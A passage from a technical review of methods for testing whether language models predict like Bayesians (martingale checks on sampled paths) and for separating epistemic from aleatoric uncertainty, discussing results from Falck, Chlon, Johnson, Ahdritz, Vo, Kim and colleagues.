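The remaining statistic, T₃, concerns epistemic uncertainty. It is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of the values fitted to the paths, which for a coin are the shares of heads. In an ordinary Bayesian model, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n if the paths grow in proportion to the data. Any sensible learner should behave similarly because the posterior variance equals the squared error of the posterior mean when both are averaged over data that the Bayesian model itself would generate. If the spread shrinks too slowly, either the model learns inefficiently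 or the spread does not reflect how much it has learned.

The recency-weighted rule, which replaces p with 0.9p + 0.1z after each toss, satisfies the martingale property exactly, so the other two statistics can't detect it, but T₃ can. If the current prediction is 1/2 and each sampled path is half as long as the data, the standard deviation of the share of heads across paths would rise slightly under this rule, from 0.23 with 20 real tosses to 0.25 with 100. Under the flat-prior rule, it would fall from 0.19 to 0.09.

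Falck and colleagues compared the language models with a Bayesian model that had the correct likelihood and a flat or very broad prior. They generated 300 sets of paths from this reference model, calculated T₁ and T₂ for each set, and judged the language models' values against the range containing 95 percent of the results for each statistic. The choice of prior hardly mattered. In one setting, replacing the flat prior with one that strongly favoured tails moved the limits of the range by only about 0.0001.

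Two details make the checks lenient. First, the checks exclude paths with unusually high or low averages, so that a few derailed paths don't determine the result. Second, they shuffle the real data separately for each path when calculating T₁ and T₂. A model that drifts up after one ordering and down after another can therefore pass, even though the martingale property must hold for each ordering.

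### What the models did

The coins in the experiments had a 30, 50 or 70 percent chance of landing 1. The measurements came from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. For both tasks, the prompts held 20, 50 or 100 data points, with 200 paths half or twice as long as the data. The patient records listed fever and diagnosis. Half the patients had a fever, and the disease affected 70 percent of those with a fever and 30 percent of those without. This task used 80 paths, each half as long as the data. The paper gives the number of records as 80 in one place and 100 in another.

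On short paths of coin tosses, most models' results stayed within the reference intervals. GPT-4 was the main exception, falling outside them for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent on paths twice as long as the data. With Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, Falck and colleagues also tried paths of 1,000 tosses after 100 real ones. The drift was worse and consistently favoured the outcome 1. If a company used such a model to complete a clinical trial, the model's forecast for a late patient would differ from its forecast for the next patient merely because it had generated the patients in between.

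The measurements were harder because a number such as 1.3 takes several tokens. When the mean was −1 and the models were given 100 real measurements, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property on short paths. When the mean was 0, models often appeared to satisfy it on short paths.

In the setting where only GPT-3.5 passed, its measurements did not drift, but they were too tightly clustered to come from any posterior with the stated likelihood. The prompt stated that the variance was 1. A Bayesian who accepts this should generate measurements with a variance slightly above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance of each draw. GPT-3.5's measurements had a variance of 0.711, with a 95 percent interval from 0.680 to 0.742.

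GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the reference model on the patient records. The analysis handled the two fever groups separately, so a complicated relationship between symptoms and disease can't explain these deviations.

The test of spread covered only a fair coin and short paths, where the models had come closest to the martingale property. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3 with 170 billion parameters and Mistral 7B were closer to the reference, although individual runs of GPT-3 still fell outside its interval. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with few tosses and too uncertain with many. No fixed prior for a coin explains both errors. A prior strongly concentrated near 1/2 would make the posterior narrow after 20 tosses, but the posterior would then also be narrower than the reference after 100.

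These results show that a model can pass one check and fail another, and that whether it passes can change with the task and the path length. The models tested are several generations old, so current ones may behave differently.

### Fine-tuning and instruction tuning

If training with log loss on exchangeable data produces Bayesian predictions, more of this training should bring a model closer to satisfying the martingale property. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which had done badly on the coin task. They trained one copy on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another on 5,000 sequences of patient records. Both copies came closer to satisfying the property, but neither passed every test.

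The partial success is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The training sequences of coin tosses had an average length of 75, but the test used 50 real and 100 imagined tosses. If the lengths are counted in tosses, many of the test predictions were at positions that seldom or never occurred in training. The experiment also used a small model and a training service with automatic settings.

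Instruction tuning may have the opposite effect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models in the study, and they generally performed worst. Falck and colleagues found the comparison between GPT-3.5 and the large GPT-3 particularly suggestive because they considered the two models similar apart from instruction tuning. But OpenAI may have changed other things between them, GPT-4 ran through a different interface, and GPT-3.5 did best on some of the measurement tasks. A proper test would compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version on identical prompts.

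### What a failed or passed check establishes

Every exchangeable model has the martingale property, so a violation too large to be chance rules out any explanation of the predictions by a prior and a likelihood that treat the data as exchangeable. It doesn't rule out other kinds of Bayesian reasoning, such as inference about a text that might change subject. That possibility doesn't help the drug company much, because the patients in its trial are exchangeable by design and the prompt includes this fact.

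A failed test also reflects the combination of model, prompt and sampling settings, and a single failure may be due to chance. Even a coherent model would fall outside a 95 percent interval in about one check out of twenty. Falck and colleagues rely on violations that are large or that recur across settings.

They accepted that small violations are inevitable because the architecture doesn't enforce the property. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance at each step of leaving the task, for example by starting an unrelated text. It would do so on 22 percent of paths of 25 points and 63 percent of paths of 100. They therefore concentrated on short paths and removed outliers. They also required the average prediction to be only roughly stable, but held the pair probabilities to the stricter 1/n standard.

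The check for drift in the mean is not sensitive enough to establish such accuracy. With 50 real tosses, about half of them heads, and 200 paths of 25 sampled tosses each, T₁ has a standard error of 0.014, so the reference interval is about ±0.027. A true difference of two percentage points between the halves of a path would put T₁ outside this interval only about 30 percent of the time. On paths of 100 tosses, the standard error is 0.007, and the same difference would be detected about 80 percent of the time. Some of the contrast between coherent short paths and drifting long ones may therefore come from the greater sensitivity of the longer test. However, the drift grew more severe on very long paths, which suggests that there was real drift as well.

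Narrowing the interval to ±0.002 would take about 38,000 short paths. With log-probabilities, it would take about 1,500. A user could then compare the model's probability of heads at the start and end of each path, which avoids the noise from individual tosses.

Sampling cannot verify the martingale property for infinite paths. Suppose a model follows the flat-prior rule for its first 1,000 tosses and the recency-weighted rule from then on. Each rule satisfies the property, so the combination does too. On paths of up to 1,000 tosses, the combination is indistinguishable from the flat-prior rule. On an infinite path, however, the tosses eventually become all heads or all tails, so in the limit all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. The company with 50 missing patients can ignore this problem, because its paths stop at patient 100. A user who wants the uncertainty about an unlimited population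 has to assume that the model would keep following the same rule on longer paths.

### What order-dependence costs

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* that a model can violate these conditions and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian. They attribute the violations to positional encodings, which give a transformer each token's position in the prompt. With these encodings, reordering the same examples can change the prediction.

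The original version of their paper mistakenly treats the martingale property as equivalent to predictions that don't depend on the order of past data. The recency-weighted rule has the martingale property even though its predictions depend on order. TabPFN ignores the order of its rows and appears to violate the martingale property. Their evidence about order-dependence is therefore not direct evidence about drift along paths.

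A later revision puts a price on order-dependence in log loss. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q^g the model's prediction when the data have ordering g, and q̄ the average of the model's predictions over orderings. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J=\sum_y b(y)\big[\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb{E}_g\log q^g(y)\big]\ge 0.$$

The left-hand side is the average extra loss, relative to the Bayesian, from using one arbitrary ordering. J is the part of this loss that averaging over orderings would remove. J can be small even when order matters a good deal. With five heads and five tails, the recency-weighted rule predicts 0.42 or 0.58, depending on whether the heads or the tails came first. Mixing these two orderings equally gives an average of 1/2, and J is only about 0.02 bits.

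Chlon and colleagues measured the excess loss in several settings. They trained small transformers on coin tosses with four common positional encodings and with none. Without an encoding, changing the order of the tosses did not change predictions beyond rounding error. At 200 tosses, the average loss exceeded that of a Bayesian reference by about 0.002 bits per toss after averaging over orderings, and by 0.005 to 0.010 bits per toss for the worst ordering sampled.

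They then changed how Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, numbered the positions in its prompt, restarting the count at each example. This reduced the variance of its predictions across orderings of the examples about 21-fold and slightly increased the loss. In a control task where the first example carried special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Order-dependence is thus useful for much of what a language model does, and removing it everywhere would be harmful.

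Averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over 16 orderings of the solved examples lowered its log loss on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and barely changed its accuracy. The probability of the correct answer varied across orderings with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. These effects matter little to someone who wants answers to such questions.

There is also evidence that the models track the numbers of heads and tosses. Chlon and colleagues used a linear formula to recover both numbers almost perfectly from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. Transplanting the relevant part of that activity from one prompt into a second moved the second prompt's prediction most of the way toward the first's, while random transplants of the same size had almost no effect. With four tosses in the prompt, the model's predictions were also much closer to a Bayesian's than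 to the raw share of heads. With 256 tosses, the Bayesian prediction and the raw share are nearly equal, so the comparison can't show which one the model follows.

### Whether a small prediction error is enough

Chlon and colleagues conclude that order-dependence rules out exact equivalence to a Bayesian posterior, but that a model's predictions can still be competitive with a Bayesian's. This is right for prediction, but dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts requires the errors from order-dependence to be small relative to the epistemic variance, which shrinks as data accumulate.

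Their measurements allow a rough comparison. If a prediction p is off by a small amount δ, the divergence in natural units is approximately δ²/(2p(1−p)). The epistemic variance under their reference model, whose prior counts as half a head and half a tail, is p(1−p)/(n+2). Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

$$\frac{\delta^2}{V}\approx 2(n+2)\,\mathrm{KL},$$

whatever the value of p. The table applies this to the divergences that Chlon and colleagues report after averaging over orderings, converted from bits.

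| Tosses in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B: divergence | Squared error relative to epistemic variance | Qwen2.5-14B: divergence | Squared error relative to epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0111 bits | 9% | 0.0186 bits | 15% |
| 16 | 0.0152 bits | 38% | 0.0122 bits | 30% |
| 64 | 0.0094 bits | 86% | 0.0086 bits | 79% |
| 256 | 0.0022 bits | 79% | 0.0010 bits | 36% |

The divergence stays below 0.02 bits, but at 64 tosses the typical squared error is nearly as large as the epistemic variance. The ratio of squared error to epistemic variance would keep falling only if the divergence shrank faster than 1/n.

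An error of this size doesn't necessarily spoil the split. If a model's probability of heads is always three percentage points too high, its paths will have the wrong centre but may have the right spread. What determines the spread is how much the prediction responds to one more toss. Let p_H and p_T be the model's predictions after an additional head or tail. The covariance of the next two tosses, which equals the epistemic variance in an exchangeable model, is

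$$p(1-p)\,(p_H-p_T).$$

With 256 tosses in the prompt, the reference model has p_H − p_T = 1/258, or 0.0039. Estimating the epistemic variance to within 10 percent requires an error below 0.0004 in this difference. The divergence for Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with errors of up to about 0.03 in a typical single prediction near 1/2. A score for single predictions can't determine whether these errors cancel in the difference.

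Log loss barely penalizes a model for getting the difference wrong. Suppose a model ignores the ten most recent tosses in its prompt and otherwise follows the reference rule. After 256 tosses of a fair coin, this would raise its log loss by about 0.0001 bits per prediction, a tenth of the smallest divergence in the table. But none of the next ten tosses it generated would affect its predictions for the others, so they would be independent, and a user who sampled paths of ten tosses would find no epistemic uncertainty.

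A small prediction error is therefore not enough for the split, though it may be all a forecaster needs. A user with log-probabilities should measure p_H and p_T directly. The difference between them after 256 tosses is so small that detecting it from samples alone takes a great many paths.

Averaging predictions over orderings of the examples doesn't guarantee the martingale property. Jayasekera and colleagues found that when they averaged over permutations, adding imagined examples changed a model's predictions less, which they interpreted as more Bayesian behaviour. Averaging makes predictions independent of the order of past data, which is one of the two requirements for exchangeability, but it can violate the other. Suppose a user takes the recency-weighted rule, which has no drift, and averages it over all orderings of the tosses, real and imagined, before each new toss. After eight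 heads in ten tosses, the averaged rule predicts heads with probability 0.695, but its expected prediction after one more toss is 0.699.

### Later tests

Even transformers trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, which ought to be the easiest case, show small violations. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) applied the martingale test to such networks. The average standard deviation of their predictions fell slightly over the first few imagined points and then stabilised. Nagler and Rügamer found that TabPFN also violates the property. Aswadi and colleagues recount that Nagler and Rügamer therefore used TabPFN only for the first step of each path, then switched to a rule that satisfies the property by construction.

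Weaker conditions are also difficult to check. One requires the expected sizes of the drifts along an infinite path to have a finite sum. Fortini and colleagues tested this on TabPFN, but the results were inconclusive because the test required so many samples. One obstacle is that a noisy estimate of a drift has a positive size even when the true drift is zero, and this noise accumulates over the steps. Fortini and colleagues later relaxed the condition so that drifts in opposite directions could cancel. The results were then encouraging for a small transformer trained on coin tosses but still inconclusive for TabPFN. Aswadi and colleagues state that no computationally practical test of these conditions exists yet for trained networks of this kind, and that nobody knows whether their way of recovering a posterior works for general language models.

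*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the term "martingale" for a different test. It compares a model's belief before and after reasoning, and measures how well the initial belief predicts the change. A Bayesian's change of mind should be unpredictable, so regressing the change on the initial belief should give a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high initial beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model is entrenching its first impression. The test checks reasoning across many questions without using imagined data points, and a score of zero would not justify splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. In a test closer to the original, Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer multiple-choice questions repeatedly, and found early drift followed by stabilisation.

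## Asking one question repeatedly while showing the earlier answers

Most questions people ask a language model come without data points. A user who wants the 50th decimal digit of π, for example, has no tosses or patient records to put in the prompt. The path method still applies if the model answers the question repeatedly, with its earlier answers included in the prompt as the data points.

Suppose a model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 when asked for the 50th digit of π, and also when asked to pick a digit at random. Its uncertainty about π is wholly epistemic, because the digit is fixed and one answer from someone who knows it would settle the matter. Its uncertainty about the random digit is wholly aleatoric. If the model treats its first answer as coming from a reliable source, then after answering 7 it should repeat 7 with certainty for π. For the random digit,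 it should still give 7 a probability of 0.1. The epistemic variance for an answer y is

$$V(y)=p(y)\,\big[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big],$$

where p(y | y) is the probability of y when the prompt already shows y as an answer. This is the covariance formula for pairs of coin tosses in a different form. It gives 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, for π, which is the whole variance, and zero for the random digit.

A model might also repeat an answer because repetition is common in its training text, or change its answer because people who ask a question twice are often dissatisfied with the first reply. Both would affect V for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

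### Training on pairs of answers

Training a model on pairs of answers can give its second answer a definite meaning. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two people, and train a model to predict both, with the first answer given as input when it predicts the second. They compare this to a student who can cheat by looking at a neighbour's paper. A student who already knows the subject gains nothing by looking, so how much the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second measures the model's lack of knowledge.

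A coin example shows why this works. Suppose half the coins in the training data land heads 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent, and the model can't tell them apart. It predicts heads on the first toss with probability 0.5. Two tosses of the same coin both land heads with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41, so a model trained on pairs learns to give a second head a probability of 0.41/0.5, or 0.82, after a first. V is then 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16. This equals the squared error of the model's first prediction, since 0.5 differs from every coin's true probability of heads by 0.4.

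Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the pair predictions are calibrated, meaning that pairs occur as often as the model predicts. The average of V then equals the average squared difference between the model's probability for an answer and the true probability. The proof doesn't require a prior or assume that the model has learned the task well. But the result is about averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that V is accurate for any single question.

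They tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label and how far off that prediction might be. The error in the estimated variance was 0.018 for an ordinary network trained on pairs and 0.009 for a more elaborate one, compared with 0.039 for the best alternative, an ensemble of eight networks. On a harder version with scrambled images, the errors were 0.022 and 0.011, compared with 0.089 for the best alternative.

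Another experiment used a small transformer trained on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each with two randomly chosen true statements as answers. Each statement y was scored by p(y)/p(y | y), where p(y | y) is the probability of giving y again after seeing it as the first answer. If a statement is equally likely to be given for every digit that makes it true, this ratio is the model's probability that the statement is true. For digit 2506, which the model had not learned, "That's an even number" scored 0.53 and a statement that the digit was seven scored 0.09. These are close to 0.5 and 0.1, the probabilities if all ten digits are equally likely. Some scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and malformed statements occasionally scored 10,000 or more.

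The method's main drawback is that it needs more than one answer per question, and most datasets have only one. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the guarantee from pairs to k answers per question. This describes the uncertainty in more detail but requires still more answers. The amount of data required grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power k. With ten possible answers, that factor is 100 for pairs and 1,000 for triples.

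### Why ordinary language models lack the guarantee

A general-purpose language model has also been trained on many questions followed by more than one answer, but rarely on two independent answers from people who know the subject. In ordinary text, a second answer may quote the first, correct it or offer an alternative, and p(y | y) reflects all of these patterns.

Each training example needs two separately observed answers to the same question. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a pair predictor trained with one answer per question can estimate only the total uncertainty. If the same answer fills both places, the model learns to copy the first into the second, so p(y | y) is 1 and V equals the total variance p(1 − p). The request for a random digit would then look like a question with a fixed but unknown answer.

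### Iterative prompting

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues nevertheless proposed in 2024 to measure epistemic uncertainty in an ordinary model by showing it its own answers. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the procedure, which they call iterative prompting:

1. Sample several answers to the question and record their probabilities.
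2. Add each answer to the prompt in turn, ask again, and record how probable every answer has become.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing and add up their probabilities.
4. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer given the first, which gives a joint distribution Q over pairs.
5. Calculate the mutual information I between the two answers, which is zero if they are independent.

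The mutual information gives a lower bound on the model's error under one assumption. Let P be the true distribution of answers, and assume that true answers to the same question are independent, so that showing one doesn't change the distribution of the next. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the model's distributions for the first and second answers. The divergence between the model's pairs and the true pairs is then

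$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P\times P)=I+\mathrm{KL}(Q_1\,\|\,P)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\,\|\,P)\;\ge\;I.$$

If a model gives all ten digits equal probability for the unknown digit of π and then repeats its first answer, the mutual information between its answers is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so the model must be at least that far from the truth. This is only a lower bound. A model that is certain of a wrong digit has zero mutual information, although its error is as large as possible.

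The bound counts dependence between answers as an error, but it doesn't identify the source of the error. A model that drew its first answer from exactly the right distribution and then copied that answer would also have high mutual information. The error would be in the second answer, but the user would wrongly conclude that the first was uninformed.

Sharma and David adapted the method to programming problems, counting two answers as the same if the programs behave identically, and tested it with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The correlation between mutual information and the share of tests that a program passed was −0.22 on easy problems and −0.24 on medium ones. Their version of semantic entropy, for which the model answers without seeing its earlier answers, had stronger correlations of −0.56 and −0.52. They suggest that the problems were unambiguous, so there was little aleatoric uncertainty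 to remove.

Another reason their results are weak evidence against iterative prompting is that a worked example contains an error, and the program that computed the scores may contain one too. For three groups of programs, they report a mutual information of 2.18 nats, but two variables with three values each can't have more than ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

The suggestion about ambiguity is plausible in any case. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) found that existing uncertainty measures work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. A benchmark in which every question has one right answer can't show whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because almost all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

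### Do models copy when they don't know?

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model copies earlier answers more when its uncertainty is epistemic. They began with artificial questions made of bits. Some questions had a fixed answer, chosen at random once, and others had a new random answer each time they appeared. A marker at the start of each question showed its type, and the same question sometimes appeared twice in one training prompt.

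They then asked the trained model questions for which it gave both answers roughly equal probability. When they showed it an answer first, it adopted that answer for questions of the fixed type, even if the answer was wrong, and ignored it for questions of the random type. The theory predicts this behaviour for a model whose training data contained the right kind of repetition.

The experiments on real language models used passages from Wikipedia. Each prompt contained a passage that stopped before some word, one of the model's own candidates for the next token, a marker that separates documents, and then the same passage without the candidate. A model that doesn't know a fact should now be surer of the next token. The uncertainty counted as epistemic if a larger model was nearly certain of that token.

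Copying identified these cases moderately well. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was tested with a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, copying ranked an epistemic case above an aleatoric one 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 56 percent for the smaller model's plain entropy. When the 30-billion-parameter model was tested with a 65-billion-parameter judge, copying gave 61 percent. With Pythia, a different family of models, copying was hardly better than guessing.

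In one comparison, removing the separator lowered the score from 68 to 56 percent. Ahdritz and colleagues attribute this to the separator making the first passage look like another document with relevant information. A chat that shows a model its own earlier reply has no such separator.

In a chat, models may avoid their earlier answers instead of copying them. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models the same questions 30 times, both in separate conversations and in a single conversation where the earlier answers stayed visible. When asked for a random digit in separate conversations, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70 percent of the time. In a single conversation, it favoured digits it had not used much, so it chose each digit about 10 percent of the time.

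This violates the martingale property, since the probability of 7 falls from 0.7 on the first answer to about 0.1 on later ones. The formula for V also fails. A model that chose uniformly at first but never picked the same digit twice in a row would have p(7 | 7) = 0, so V would be 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.01, but a variance can't be negative.

GPT-4o spread out its answers even to hard factual questions, such as the 50th digit of π, where, unlike with random digits, the user had not asked for variety. Its most common answer had an average share of 0.68 across separate conversations and 0.39 within a single one. A model that is uncertain about a fixed fact should settle on one answer within each conversation and vary between conversations. Vo and colleagues interpret the change as the model reconsidering its answers. Given this behaviour, applying the path method to the raw conversation would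 understate epistemic uncertainty or give a negative value.

### A hundred answers in a list

Kim and colleagues ask for all the answers in one list instead of over several chat turns. They give Llama 3.1 8B a multiple-choice question and ask for 100 lines with one letter each. They instruct the model to assign each option a probability of being correct, without writing the probabilities down, and then draw every line from that distribution. The prompt includes sample lists for a model that is certain, nearly certain, or undecided between two options.

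Kim and colleagues used 200 questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and 200 from the harder part of the ARC science questions. They also used TinyMMLU, which has 100 exam questions on many subjects. They calculated the exact probabilities of the answer letters after each partial list.

On a CommonsenseQA question, the average probabilities shifted substantially over about the first five answers and then levelled off. This early shift violates the martingale property. Kim and colleagues compare it to the burn-in of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from a distribution in which statisticians discard the early draws. They suggest that a handful of past answers gives the model enough information about its own uncertainty that further answers should not change its predictions.

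One of the two ways they tried to shorten this phase was to add seed answers to the prompt. They got each seed by asking the plain question separately before requesting the list, and used either one or five new seeds for each path. Five seeds largely removed the early drift.

The other is fine-tuning. Let $\hat p^{(k)}$ be the model's average prediction for the k-th answer from now, estimated by sampling the answers in between. The training loss is

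$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{k_1<k_2}\,H\big(\hat p^{(k_2)},\,\hat p^{(k_1)}\big),$$

where H is the cross-entropy, the expected log loss of the second distribution on answers drawn from the first. The later prediction counts as a fixed target, so training moves the earlier prediction toward it. They call this the self-consistency loss. It uses pairs within the next six answers, where the drift is concentrated, and training questions from CommonsenseQA only. Drift fell on all three collections.

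Kim and colleagues also prove that a small loss implies approximate coherence. If the KL divergence between any two of these predictions is at most ε after every history, their probabilities for any answer differ by at most √(ε/2). The guarantee is fairly loose, since an ε of 0.01 allows a shift of seven percentage points. It also requires the condition to hold at every distance, while training covers only the first six answers.

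### Accuracy and calibration

The table gives the percentage of questions for which the most probable answer was correct. For the original models, Kim and colleagues measured an answer's probability by its letter's share of long lists, averaged over paths. For the fine-tuned models, they used the prediction for the next answer.

| Procedure | Llama 3.1 8B: CommonsenseQA | ARC | TinyMMLU | OLMo 3 7B: CommonsenseQA | ARC | TinyMMLU |
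|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78.0 | 80.5 | 61.2 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.2 |
| List, no seeds | 50.0 | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.4 | 63.8 | 44.0 |
| List, one seed | 74.0 | 77.8 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 49.0 |
| List, five seeds | 78.0 | 80.7 | 61.2 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 78.0 | 81.5 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0 | 80.5 | 62.2 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 52.0 |

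Without seeds, Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA falls from 78.0 to 50.0 percent, and five seeds bring it back to 78.0 percent. Each figure comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the fall is far too large to be chance, but a difference of one or two points could be. The larger OLMo 3.1 32B shows the same pattern, scoring 56.0 percent without seeds and 75.2 percent with five.

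The fine-tuning was meant to make seeds unnecessary, but Kim and colleagues report the fine-tuned models' accuracy only with seeds. It is therefore unknown whether fine-tuning alone would prevent the fall in accuracy.

This table for Llama 3.1 8B also includes two measures of how well the probabilities matched the outcomes. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Lower is better for every measure in the table.

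| Procedure | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | Log loss | Brier score | ARC: calibration error | TinyMMLU: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.107 | 3.04 | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.246 |
| List, no seeds | 0.127 | 1.52 | 0.643 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| List, one seed | 0.152 | 0.91 | 0.384 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| List, five seeds | 0.197 | 0.88 | 0.432 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 0.114 | 0.97 | 0.354 | 0.194 | 0.123 |
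| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 0.067 | 0.79 | 0.330 | 0.085 | 0.157 |

The improvement in log loss is large and consistent. The direct question's loss of 3.04 on CommonsenseQA probably comes from a few extreme mistakes. If all of it came from the 22 percent of questions the model got wrong, the model would have given the correct answers to those questions a typical probability of about one in a million. Averaging over paths moderates such extreme probabilities, whether or not the paths are coherent.

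The other measures are mixed. On CommonsenseQA, five seeds reduced the original model's drift, but its calibration error and Brier score were worse than with the direct question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reducing drift doesn't always improve calibration. The corresponding figures for OLMo 3 7B are hard to interpret because its log loss and Brier score on CommonsenseQA are identical with zero seeds and with five, although accuracy differs by 16 points. This suggests a copying error in the table.

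### Is the stable distribution what the model believed?

Kim and colleagues describe the distribution that the list settles into as the model's true belief, which the model can't reach at the start. For lists without seeds, the accuracy figures are evidence against this. If the direct answer is right on 78 percent of the questions and the list's top answer on 50 percent, the two must differ on at least 28 percent of the questions. The distribution is therefore a poor guide to how far a user should trust the direct answer, because its top answer is often a different one.

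They also argue that seeds leave the average belief unchanged because, by the law of total expectation, averaging over the first few answers of a path gives back the original distribution. This argument requires the seeds to be drawn in the same way as the first answers in the list, but they come from the plain question, which uses a different prompt. The accuracies with and without seeds are 78.0 and 50.0 percent. If the average beliefs were equal, the accuracies would differ only by sampling error.

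Another problem is that the prompt tells the model to ignore its previous answers and give "an i.i.d. sample from your distribution", meaning independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4, and follows this instruction perfectly. About 60 percent of the letters will be B on every path, so the whole variance of 0.24 counts as aleatoric. But the question has one correct answer, and knowing it would remove all the uncertainty. The instruction makes uncertainty about a fact appear as random variation between draws. The opposite happened in the π example, where ignorance made the second answer repeat the first.

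The split therefore depends on whether the prompt presents earlier answers as evidence. A model can satisfy the martingale property under both kinds of prompt and still give opposite results for the same question.

As Kim and colleagues say, the levelling-off also does not prove that the later answers satisfy the martingale property. Suppose a model chooses B or C with equal probability for its first answer and then alternates. The average probability of B is 1/2 at every position. But after a first B, the model gives B a probability of 0 for the next answer and 1 for the one after, whereas the martingale property requires these two probabilities to be equal after every history.

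Kim and colleagues' measure of drift is stricter than the plot of averages and would detect this model's drift. It takes a particular history of up to eight answers and compares the prediction for the next answer with the predictions for later ones. But they use only one history of each length, chosen from the five most likely, so the measure could miss drift after less typical histories. In a preliminary extension, OLMo 3.1 32B wrote many solutions in sequence to mathematics and science problems, and they tracked only the solutions' average position in the model's internal representation. This average also drifted at first and then became steadier.

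### A program that only copies

Even if a sampler satisfied the martingale property exactly after every history, its epistemic variance could have nothing to do with the question. For example, a program that never reads the question could start with three Bs and two Cs as seed answers. It would then produce each new answer by copying one of the earlier answers, including the seeds, chosen uniformly at random.

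The program is a Pólya urn that starts with three balls of one colour and two of the other, so it is exchangeable and has the martingale property exactly. It would pass every coherence check described so far, including comparisons of early pairs with late ones.

The limiting share of Bs has a Beta(3, 2) distribution, with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of

$$\frac{3\times2}{5^2\times6}=0.04.$$

The total variance of one answer is 0.24, so the decomposition splits it into 0.04 epistemic and 0.20 aleatoric. The figures would be the same if the question were about the capital of France, the next toss of a coin or the 50th digit of π.

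The decomposition is mathematically correct here, and 0.04 correctly describes how uncertain the program's own long-run share of Bs is. But five answers that a language model has made up are not evidence about the question. The same urn would be a sensible Bayesian model of a real coin, because three heads and two tails would tell us something about the coin.

The number of seeds alone determines the split. With s seeds of which a share b are B, the epistemic variance is b(1 − b)/(s + 1), or one-sixth of the total for five seeds. If each path gets its own seeds, as in Kim and colleagues' procedure, the variation among the seeds adds to this. Let p be the probability of B in response to the plain question. The variance of the limit across paths is then

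$$\frac{p(1-p)}{s}+\frac{p(1-p)}{s+1}\Big(1-\frac1s\Big)=\frac{2}{s+1}\,p(1-p).$$

The program would report all of its uncertainty as epistemic with one seed, a third of it with five, and about a tenth with 20. Adding seeds to stabilise the list would therefore reduce the reported epistemic uncertainty without providing any new information.

Copying would also explain why five seeds restore accuracy. Averaged over many paths, the copying program gives each answer the same probability it had under the direct question, so the accuracy is the same too. In all six comparisons in the accuracy table, the list with five seeds scores within two points of the direct question. This result is equally consistent with a model that has a coherent belief and one that mostly repeats the seeds.

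Copying alone can't explain both models' results. With one seed, a model that only copied would repeat that seed forever, and enough paths would again reproduce the direct accuracy. Llama comes close on CommonsenseQA, with 74.0 percent against 78.0, but OLMo 3 7B reaches only 60.0 percent against 75.0, so something other than the seed evidently influences its list.

A user can measure the influence of the seeds by keeping them and replacing the question with an unrelated one that has the same answer letters. If the probabilities hardly change, the model is copying the seeds. Another check is to use five wrong answers as seeds for a question that the model reliably answers correctly without them. The seeds should then have little effect, just as Johnson and colleagues' trained model gains nothing from peeking when it can already predict the digit.

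## Bounding reducible uncertainty with a few imagined examples

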